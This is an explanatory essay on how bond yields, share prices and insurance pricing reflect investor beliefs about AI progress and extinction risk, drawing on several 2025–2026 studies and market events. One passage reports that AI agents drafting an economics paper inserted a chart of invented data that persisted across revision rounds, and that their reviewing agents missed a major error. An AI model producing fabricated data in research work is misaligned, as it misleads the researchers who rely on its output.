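On average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities around the release of a new AI model, and they were still lower six weeks later. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the ten-year rate by about the same amount. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell along with ordinary ones.

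The windows overlap heavily because each lasts 61 trading days and 16 of the 30 release dates are in 2025. An average day that year was in nearly four windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. This works only if all releases have the same effect at the same distance from their release dates, an assumption they accept is imperfect.

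### Whether chance could explain the falls

Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce such falls. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the release dates with random trading days, as many in each year as there were real releases. The test assumes that companies' release dates within a year are as good as random.

That assumption fails if, for example, one company's launch prompts a rival to release its model sooner. Their other method, a time-shift test, allows for this by keeping the real release dates and moving the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The test needs a long stretch of data after each release, so they dropped releases after 7 July 2025. Having fewer releases makes a real effect harder to detect.

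They also separated releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress from those that disappointed, using a Metaculus question that asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier near the time of 17 releases and later near the time of 13.

The table gives p-values, each the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The p-values include a correction for testing many bonds at once.

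| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong that bond yields fell within three weeks of releases that brought the forecast date closer. The evidence that the fall lasted six weeks is much weaker, especially when all 30 releases are counted.

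A clear result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but another test supports the split. In the 15-day window, yields tended to fall most around the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast furthest toward an earlier date. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. With a window of 30 days either side, it dropped to 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

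Andrews and Farboodi checked several other explanations. The March 2023 releases came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have sent investors into government bonds, but leaving out any one date made little difference. When they left out two or three dates, the direction of the result stayed the same, but it was sometimes no longer statistically significant. The falls in yields around good-news releases also remained unusual at long maturities when Andrews and Farboodi drew the comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, technology conferences or Treasury auctions.

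### How the result changed from the 2025 version

In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi used only 15 release dates, all from 2023 and 2024, and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took the median change over the 15 trading days either side of each release. Some of the dates have since changed. The date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and the date for OpenAI's o1 moved from December to September 2024, when a preview appeared. Reasonable people can disagree about when a model is released, and with so few events the choice of dates could affect the result.

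In the 2025 version, yields fell mostly on long-term bonds. Farboodi said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested investors expected AI's effects in a few years rather than immediately. In the new version, yields fell by similar amounts at most maturities around good-news releases, and TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, which removes much of the support for her interpretation.

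The 2025 version also has an awkward result that the later one doesn't resolve. If model releases bring unusually important news, yields should move more than usual around them, in either direction. The moves were of ordinary size, but more of them were downward than chance would suggest. Andrews and Farboodi had expected the opposite pattern.

Another reason for caution is that investors could have learned to anticipate the falls. Traders who noticed that yields tend to fall around releases could buy bonds beforehand, and enough such trades would make the pattern disappear. Yields can keep falling around releases only if AI news keeps surprising investors in the same direction. That is possible, since both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but three years is a long time for that to continue.

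### What the falls imply about growth and extinction

To translate yields into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use a model in which one typical investor stands for everyone. They look at forward rates, which are the rates on loans that start in the future, and calculate them from TIPS yields for loans that start in ten years and end up to ten years later. In the model,

change in forward rate ≈ γ × change in expected growth + change in hazard rate

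where γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The hazard rate covers two extreme outcomes, extinction and an abundance so complete that money no longer matters.

Around the average release, forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points more than they did around an average date. About 1.3% of randomly chosen sets of dates produced a larger fall. If lower growth expectations explain the whole difference and γ is 2, investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points per release. If the hazard rate explains the whole difference, they cut their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Many combinations of the two fit equally well, including a 0.05-point rise in expected growth and a fall of about 0.2 points in the hazard rate.

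Yields fell by almost the same amount across maturities, which does not fit another possible cause, greater uncertainty about growth. Such uncertainty lowers yields by making people save more. If nobody knows whether AI will add a point to growth every year or subtract one, the gap between the good and bad futures widens with time, so yields would fall most on the longest-term bonds.

Extinction and abundance have the same effect on bond prices in this model because both make a future dollar worthless. After extinction nobody is left to spend it, and in complete abundance people already have whatever it could buy. A 10% chance of either before a bond matures lowers the bond's price by 10%. We therefore can't tell from a fall in yields whether investors think extinction or abundance has become less likely.

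The totals are hard to believe. Across 30 releases, the growth reading implies that investors cut expected annual growth by 1.47 points, more than half of the 2.5% a year that forecasters still expect for the US economy. The extreme-outcome reading implies that the yearly probability fell by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least that high in late 2022. A yearly probability of 2.93% adds up to about 45% over twenty years, and hardly any bond investors can have thought extinction or abundance that likely before ChatGPT existed. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and their assumptions implausible, and turn to other models.

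In an October 2025 op-ed, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote that the bond market's signal suggested investors were "unconvinced" that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. They are less confident in their July 2026 paper, concluding only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and that their data can't show which explanation of the falls in yields is right.

The study is too imprecise to rule out a gradual rise in fear of extinction. If each of the 30 releases had added 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk of extinction that investors assumed, that risk would have gone from zero to 0.30%, which is equivalent to the concerned experts' 20% by 2100. The study can barely distinguish a fall of ten basis points from chance, so it could not detect an average rise of one basis point per release. The results do count against a large jump in fear at each release,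 unless something else pushed yields down by more.

### Comparing two bonds that pay on the same date

Andrews and Farboodi have a way to check whether changes in the chance of an extreme outcome could fully explain the moves in yields. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond that pays in twenty years costs $40, and a TIPS bond that pays on the same day costs $60. If investors start to expect a 10% chance of extinction before then, the prices fall to $36 and $54. The ratio of the two prices stays at two thirds, because extinction would cancel both payments.

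A change in the price of ordinary Treasury bonds relative to TIPS must therefore come from investors' beliefs about the futures in which money still matters. Around AI releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS of the same maturity. The change was marginally significant for bonds of nine years or longer and clearer at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that a lower chance of extinction or abundance can't be the only cause of the falls in yields. Since ordinary bonds gain more than TIPS when inflation slows, investors also seem to have expected lower inflation in the long run.

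The test doesn't show that the chance of extinction stayed the same, because that chance could have changed along with inflation expectations. It also assumes that extinction is equally likely in high-inflation and low-inflation futures. If fast AI progress both holds prices down and carries most of the risk, a fall in extinction risk would add low-inflation futures to those investors expect to survive, and the ratio would rise even if nothing else had changed. The test is still useful because it needs no assumption about how investors value consumption, but it probably can't rule out that only extinction risk changed.

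### Richer shareholders, extra saving and safer government debt

In Maresca's 2026 model, AI moves wealth towards shareholders and worried workers buy safe bonds, so yields can fall while growth speeds up. Farboodi gave MIT Sloan a similar possible explanation, that investors expect AI to displace workers and increase inequality, but said she had no specific evidence for it.

This explains the direction of the falls better than their size. Yields fall only slightly in the model, but Björkegren (2026) calculates in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that the falls found in the 2025 version add up to about 1.5 percentage points over two years. Share prices don't support the explanation either, because the S&P 500 and Nvidia's stock mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies throughout the period, so their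 owners could have become much richer without it showing in the stock market.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, interprets the falls in bond yields around AI model releases as a response to news that AI will bring a richer economy with lower interest rates. In his model, AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Their extra savings eventually lower the interest rate. The economy can settle with either little capital or a lot, and optimistic investors can push it into the high-capital state by overpaying for AI companies for long enough.

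But interest rates in his model rise during the investment boom and fall only once the capital is in place. News that a boom is coming should raise short-term real yields and lower only distant ones. Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, from two years upwards, after good-news releases. That is strong evidence against this version of the savings explanation, although a model in which wealth rises first and investment follows might still fit the findings.

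A third explanation is that AI makes US government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron use the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of how the budget responds to growth. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending, such as Social Security, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion.

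The paper puts the resulting fall in nominal yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. It finds that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 model releases. With either estimate, the average release would need to raise expected productivity growth by only about a hundredth of a percentage point to explain that fall. This change in beliefs is much more plausible than those in the single-investor model.

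Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors had become less worried about the US government's finances. The prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default, barely moved around releases. If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between yields on company bonds and Treasury bonds should have widened after good-news releases, but it didn't.

The evidence from default swaps is weaker than it looks, because Kung and his co-authors expect better public finances to lower yields mainly by reducing expected inflation and the term premium, and default swaps don't insure against changes in either. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* uses a Federal Reserve staff model to attribute about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a smaller term premium. That estimate is consistent with the fiscal explanation, though PIMCO manages bond funds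 and so has a commercial interest in good news for bonds.

The falls in short-term TIPS yields are hard to explain by changes in inflation risk or term premium, because TIPS already protect investors against inflation and a two-year bond carries little term premium. One explanation that fits better is that investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates sooner, perhaps because they thought AI would hold down prices or reduce employment.

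None of these explanations directly accounts for why yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Almost all of those changes date from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% by autumn 2023, so they are weak evidence about releases in 2024 and 2025.

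### Yields rise after open-weight releases

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's original list were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that makes them. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, modify and run it. Björkegren repeated the study with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones.

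Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower, relative to its trend, than fifteen days before it. After an open-weight release, it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by less, and inflation expectations rose after open releases and fell after closed ones.

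The difference between the two groups is clearer than the rise after open releases alone, which some of Björkegren's checks could not distinguish from the ordinary trend. He also divided the models by their Arena score, their distance from the best model at the time, their effect on Metaculus forecasts and, for open models, whether a Chinese company made them. None of these mattered consistently. His result on Metaculus forecasts conflicts with the central finding of the July 2026 paper. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell after good-news releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

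If the pattern is real, safer government debt does not easily explain it. Open models should also make workers more productive and raise tax revenue, so yields should fall after their release too. A difference in who gets the money explains the pattern better. A closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one lets many businesses share the gains, so workers who own bonds have less reason to save. Businesses might also borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would push yields up.

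Fear of extinction could also raise yields after open releases, because some people think publishing weights makes dangerous AI impossible to control. Björkegren quotes Yudkowsky calling the practice "sheer catastrophe". But this explanation would also require closed releases to make investors feel safer. Closed models are usually the most capable, and few people who worry about extinction are reassured by a more powerful one.

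### Data that would separate the explanations

Comparing bond yields across countries would be a good first test of why AI releases might lower them. If AI lowers yields by improving US public finances, the effect should be much smaller in Switzerland, which has little government debt, than in the United States. If anxious workers or rich shareholders are buying more safe assets, yields should fall in both countries, because investors can buy bonds abroad. Records of who buys bonds after a release would help distinguish workers' purchases from shareholders'.

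Bonds sold by AI companies complicate any study of more recent releases. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt in 2026 by early June, and that analysts partly blamed AI investment for the rise in 30-year Treasury yields in May to their highest level since 2007. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) explains that such borrowing adds to the long-term debt that investors must absorb. Companies don't usually time their bond sales to model releases, so AI could lower yields around releases and raise them the rest of the time.

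But AI debt probably isn't the main reason for the rise. Ten-year yields gained 51 basis points between late February and late May, and PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026) attributes 38 of them to changed expectations about interest rates. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that investors now demand higher premiums on many technology companies' bonds, which makes those bonds a weaker substitute for Treasury debt.

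The releases of 2026 are a better test than further analysis of the old ones, because researchers could choose the dates, the length of the window and the split between open and closed models before looking at yields. If yields again fall after closed releases and rise after open ones, luck will be a much less likely explanation. If they don't, the original pattern may have been chance, since there were only 30 dates and many ways to divide them.

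## What stock prices can show about AI danger

A share is a claim on profits that may be decades away, so a real chance of human extinction should lower share prices. But the effect is smaller than people tend to assume, and a rise in expected profits can offset it completely.

### How growth can hide the risk

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $4 next year, and investors expect the dividend to grow at a rate g every year after that. If they want a yearly return of r, they will pay $4 divided by r − g. To allow for extinction they add the hazard rate δ, as lenders do:

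price / dividend = 1 / (r + δ − g)

Here r is the return investors would want if extinction were impossible, so the danger enters only through δ.

If r is 7%, g is 3% and investors see no danger, the ratio is 25 and the share costs $100. A 2% risk of extinction every year, which adds up to about one in three over twenty years, cuts the ratio to about 17 and the price to $67. But if investors also expect dividends to grow by 5% a year, the ratio returns to 25. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether investors expect a safe world with ordinary growth or a dangerous one with faster growth.

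Two extra percentage points of growth for ever is a strong assumption. Dividends can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, and faster growth across the economy should also raise r, cancelling some or all of the gain. Growth offsets the risk's effect on the share price most when profits grow faster than most people's incomes, as they might if AI does work that companies now pay people to do. The fast growth needn't last for ever to offset the risk. If dividends grew 8% a year for about twelve years and 3% a year after that, the share would cost about $99 despite the 2% risk.

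The table shows the price of the same $100 share under different beliefs about extinction, assuming in each case that every investor holds the same belief and that growth stays at 3%.

| What all investors believe about extinction | Price of the share |
|---|---|
| 3% by 2100, with the same yearly risk afterwards | $99 |
| 20% by 2100, with the same yearly risk afterwards | $93 |
| 10% within ten years, none afterwards | $92 |
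| 2% every year for ever | $67 |
| 50% within ten years, none afterwards | $58 |

A gap of $7 or $8 is hard to detect because no one knows what the share would cost without the danger. One more percentage point of expected growth raises the price from $100 to $133, so an observer would need to know investors' growth forecasts to within about a third of a point to detect the 20% risk that the concerned experts gave.

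High share prices are better evidence that investors don't hold some other beliefs. If most investors thought extinction within ten years was as likely as not, prices would stay high only if they were also enormously optimistic about profits. Investors would also have good reason to sell if they expected a market crash that people would survive, because cash would still buy things afterwards.

### Nuclear war and the bullish investor

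Investors may also leave extinction out of their calculations. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin, chief strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, sent clients a note called *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%, and advised clients to "stay bullish on stocks" over the same period.

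After some people took him to mean that shares would go up in a nuclear war, he explained in eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022) that everything would go down, so no investment could protect anyone. Investors could prepare only for the 90% chance of no such war, in which case he expected a panic and then a recovery. He had also bought a couple of bottles of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

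The economist Willem Buiter (2022) agreed that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse, but he thought investors should still take the risk of one into account. In the full essay, which Daily Maverick reprinted, he argues that a share's fair price is the value of its expected future payments, and that those expectations should include the possibility of a world without profits. If investors had underestimated the danger, shares were too expensive. He called this an "apocalypse-denial bubble" and pointed out that it could burst without a war, in which case short sellers would make money.

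A 10% chance of annihilation within a year lowers the expected value of shares and cash by the same proportion, just as it does for two bonds that pay on the same date. Berezin is therefore right that the danger shouldn't change the choice between them, but Buiter is also right that it should make both less attractive than spending the money now.

The danger therefore lowers share prices mainly by making people save less, which also raises interest rates. Fund managers decide where to invest clients' money, but not how much of it clients spend. So even if most fund managers privately agreed with Berezin's 10%, share prices could stay about where they were.

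Buiter notes that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 7% in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and recovered most of that when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. The fall doesn't show that investors were reacting to the risk of annihilation, since a smaller war would also have badly hurt business.

### AI stocks as insurance against AI

High share prices for AI companies could even reflect fear of AI. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, models a sudden jump in AI's abilities, a "singularity", that makes the world richer but the typical investor poorer. In his main example, total consumption rises by 50% but the investor's share of it halves, so the investor has 25% less to spend.

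When this happens, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. The household is also poorer, so a dollar is worth about three times as much to it. AI shares are therefore a good hedge, and the household will pay extra for them beforehand.

The household can't insure itself completely because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable stock and don't sell it to the public. If ordinary investors could buy all of it, most of the extra price would disappear. Chen's model therefore predicts that, other things equal, listings such as the one Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 would make existing AI shares a little less expensive relative to the rest of the market.

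The more likely a singularity is to kill everyone, the smaller the gap between AI shares and others, because AI shares are worth more as insurance only if people survive. The table gives some of Chen's results.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price/dividend, AI stocks | Price/dividend, other stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
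| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The third and fifth rows are almost the same, although one describes investors who see no risk of extinction and the other describes investors who see a risk of 0.2% a year, or about 14% by 2100. With prices this close, we can't tell which group is trading, even if the model is exactly right.

The model may also be wrong about why AI shares are expensive. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits his account. But he acknowledges that part of the difference comes from higher earnings, and that both indexes contain AI companies. Investors who simply expect large profits from AI would also push these shares up. The model shows that fear could account for part of the price, but it doesn't measure how much.

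### A model that AI agents built

AI agents wrote most of the paper, which is a reason to check it. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and worked in a loop in which one planned improvements, another made them, and others tested the result. Chen picked the best of five drafts and ran the loop on it for 36 rounds. He then gave up on passing every test and corrected a handful of errors by hand.

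Chen acknowledges several errors. The first draft opened with a chart of invented data, and three rounds later the chart still contained some. The agents misdescribed the main paper the model builds on and missed other relevant work, including Andrews and Farboodi's study. They also treated consumption after extinction as zero, though treating it as undefined would be cleaner.

The most serious error is the claim that households might rationally block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, because they can't insure against losing out. Chen says the fault was his for not telling the agents to leave extinction out of that part, which would have made the claim correct. The agents assigned to find mistakes missed the error.

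The prices don't depend on that claim. A step-by-step calculation from Chen's assumptions reproduces the 26.5 and 13.3 in the table. The paper's shortcut formula is much less reliable because it assumes that every later singularity raises AI dividends as much as the first. For AI stocks at a 1% yearly chance, it gives about 76 instead of 26.5.

### The Citrini essay of February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small firm Citrini Research and a co-author, Alap Shah, published an essay about an AI disaster, which investors could react to when markets opened the next day. The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and borrowers default. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The preface, reproduced in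 OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*.

On the Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. Losses were much larger among the kinds of companies the essay discussed. *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026), a market report by Briefing.com, says that a fund of software companies fell 4.7% and American Express fell 7.2%. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years* (Vlastelica and Ford, 2026) reports that DoorDash fell at least 6%, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard at least 4%. If the essay had caused the whole fall in the index, and investors had taken its 38% crash literally, they would have raised their probability of the crash by about 2.6 percentage points.

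There are good reasons to doubt that the essay caused all of it. President Trump had just raised a global tariff from 10% to 15%, and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) mentions the tariffs before AI. IBM's 13% fall, its worst day since 2000, followed a post by Anthropic about using Claude to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that mostly runs on IBM machines. Asset managers were already under pressure because one of them, Blue Owl Capital, had restricted withdrawals.

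The timing also casts some doubt on the idea that the essay caused Monday's fall. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat that day and briefly rose, although the essay had been out since Sunday. The index had a larger fall, of 1.6%, on 12 February, ten days before the essay appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) attributes that fall to the same fear that AI would hurt established businesses.

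The essay's effect is most plausible for the companies it named. Neither tariffs nor COBOL obviously explains why investors would sell a food delivery company. But MGM, which runs casinos, also fell 6.9% that day, and reporters naturally listed the named companies that had fallen. A proper test would compare every company in the essay with similar ones it left out. Without that test, it seems fair to say that the essay probably hurt some payment and delivery stocks, but that its effect on the whole market is doubtful.

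The essay contained no secret information. Anyone could have worked out the scenario a week earlier, so under the efficient market hypothesis it shouldn't have moved prices much. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* suggests that the essay could have moved them because investors had little else to go on. Goldman Sachs had found that 70% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on calls with investors, but only two had put a figure on its effect on their earnings.

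Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It reported that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% over the year and that daily use of AI at work was roughly steady. It argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than existed, and that competition for it would raise its price until some people cost less to employ than AI. Its main theoretical point was that output can't soar while demand collapses, because somebody has to buy what the economy produces.

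That last point is correct but proves less than Citadel suggests. Total spending would still equal total output if data centre owners did the buying while former office workers defaulted on their mortgages. Citadel concedes that wages could collapse as a share of income if AI replaces people easily enough, but its argument then relies on governments and investors to make up the lost spending. Lichtenberg describes a precedent for at least part of the scenario, a period of British industrialisation when output per person grew but wages stagnated. The job advertisements were decent evidence that no crisis had begun by February 2026, but weak evidence about what would happen in 2028.

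The fall didn't last. By mid-September the S&P 500 was about 11% higher than at the close on 23 February.

### Coxon's resignation and the sell-off of 14 September 2026

In September investors heard warnings about extinction itself. On Tuesday the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Both men said that current models pose no such threat.

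Coxon left Anthropic with no shares because he had worked there for four months and employees must stay six months to own any, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Leaving then cost him money, which counts against the suspicion that he was advertising the company's products.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia index of chip companies was down 5.1% in early trading. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in AI, fell by as much as 13.2%, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, by 5.9%.

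The chip index closed 5.9% lower but was still up 57% for the year, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The S&P 500 lost only 0.48%.

### Whether investors priced danger or lower spending

Fear of extinction should lower the price of every share. Fear that AI companies will spend less should lower the share prices of their suppliers but have little effect on most other firms. It might even raise the share prices of businesses that AI threatens. Comparing the closing prices across these groups can help distinguish the two fears.

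| Shares | Change on 14 September | If extinction fear rose | If expected AI spending fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip companies (Philadelphia index) | −5.9% | Down | Down |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday (business software) | +4% to +7.4% | Down | Up |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% | Down | Unclear |
| Health care companies | +1.35% | Down | Little change |

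The health care figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) and the cybersecurity figures from finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Within the S&P 500, about 1.3 companies rose for every one that fell. The index still lost ground because some of the companies that fell, such as Nvidia, are very large. This pattern fits lower expected spending on AI much better than a jump in fear of extinction.

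Market professionals quoted that day also talked mostly about money. Sosnick warned of the consequences if a slowdown led companies to rethink their AI spending. Deutsche Bank thought it unlikely that companies would hold back while rivals pushed ahead. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, saw a considerable new risk for chip companies but didn't expect a massive slowdown.

Some investors didn't believe the warnings. Michael Burry, famous for betting against American housing before 2008, called them "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist quoted by Nishant and Lakshmi in Reuters, was wary of established companies protecting their position and of confident predictions that nobody can quantify. If most investors agreed with these two, the prices reflect investors' disbelief and are very little evidence of whether the warnings were right.

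Cybersecurity share prices are the most likely to have reflected danger. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Customers who feared that would buy more protection, so these shares would be a hedge against a survivable disaster, much like the AI shares in Chen's model. But investors' relief could also explain the prices. CrowdStrike had lost almost 10% on 23 February, when investors worried that AI would replace security and software companies, and a slower AI industry would threaten the company less.

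Inflation and interest rates complicate the comparison. The ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5% that day, for the first time since 2023. Traders saw a roughly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on the Wednesday. Oil rose to almost $106 a barrel after attacks on Saudi energy facilities. Higher interest rates raise r for every company, so they could account for the whole 0.48% fall in the S&P 500, but they can't easily explain why software rose and chips fell, since both depend on profits far in the future.

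The order of events also suggests that the sell-off was about spending. Mint's *US market crash* describes a brief rally in chip stocks in the session before the sell-off. That session was Friday 11 September, three days after Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone. Chip stocks fell on the first trading day after executives proposed to slow down. This is only a hint, because one Friday's rally could have had many causes, but the warning did not stop investors from buying chip stocks.

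If every investor had adopted Hubinger's minimum probability of 10% within a decade, the whole market should have lost about 8%. If nothing else affected prices, the actual fall in the S&P 500 corresponds to a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in that probability. Other things clearly did affect prices, so the true change could have been somewhat larger, or zero.

A credible slowdown might also have made investors feel safer. If they had believed the concerned experts' 20% by 2100 and thought that slower development would halve the yearly risk, shares in companies that don't depend on AI should have risen by almost 4%. Health care shares rose by about a third of that, but this is weak evidence because Bank of America fell 5.1% in the same session on a forecast of lower fees, and traders were expecting a rate rise. The possibility still matters for anyone who watches AI stocks for signs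 of danger, because chip shares would fall on the day that governments or companies agreed to stop building dangerous systems, even though extinction had just become less likely.

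## Insurance and prediction markets

Share prices reflect the danger from AI along with growth, interest rates and everything else that affects a company. Insurance policies and prediction-market contracts pay out on a named event, so their prices should measure its likelihood more directly. But insurers price modest AI losses and avoid the largest ones, and no ordinary market can price extinction.

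### How insurers set a premium

A premium starts from the expected loss. A company with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million costs its insurer $10,000 a year on average. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a formula for AI, slightly condensed here:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

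Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The adjustments account for the customer's industry and the design of its AI system. The accumulation loading is a surcharge for the risk that one cause leads to claims from many customers at once.

That surcharge can be larger than the expected loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one above. If their losses are independent, it expects about ten claims a year and almost never gets more than twenty, so $10 million of spare capital is enough. If investors want 5% a year for putting that capital at risk, each premium rises by $500.

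Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and fail together. The expected loss per company is still $10,000, but one year in a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion. Keeping that much capital available costs $50 million a year, so each company pays $60,000 before expenses and profit. Anyone who read the premium as a probability would estimate the risk at 6%, when it is 1%.

Insurers charge more when a loss could strike many policyholders at once, which is a realistic worry for AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. They also charge more when they don't know how likely a loss is. A high premium can therefore mean that a loss is likely, that it would strike many policyholders together, or that the insurer is unsure of the probability.

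Most policies also last only a year. The concerned experts' estimated risk of about 0.3% a year would add only $150,000 to the yearly cost of a $50 million policy, even if every such catastrophe left survivors to claim. An increase that small could easily go undetected among the other loadings.

### Exclusions and dedicated AI policies

Most insurers haven't priced AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that, according to the broker Aon, more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that ordinary business policies neither mention nor exclude it. Low premiums on such policies are weak evidence about AI risk, because insurers may not have considered it. They had overlooked terrorism in the same way, and rushed to exclude it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

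In 2025 several large insurers began asking US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. *The coverage gap* quotes W. R. Berkley's proposed wording, which excludes claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies that protect directors and professional advisers. Regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

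Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover AI-related losses, though often only for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim and notes that some insurers exclude failures that hit many customers at once.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers that much against errors by AI models. The largest AI companies would like to buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

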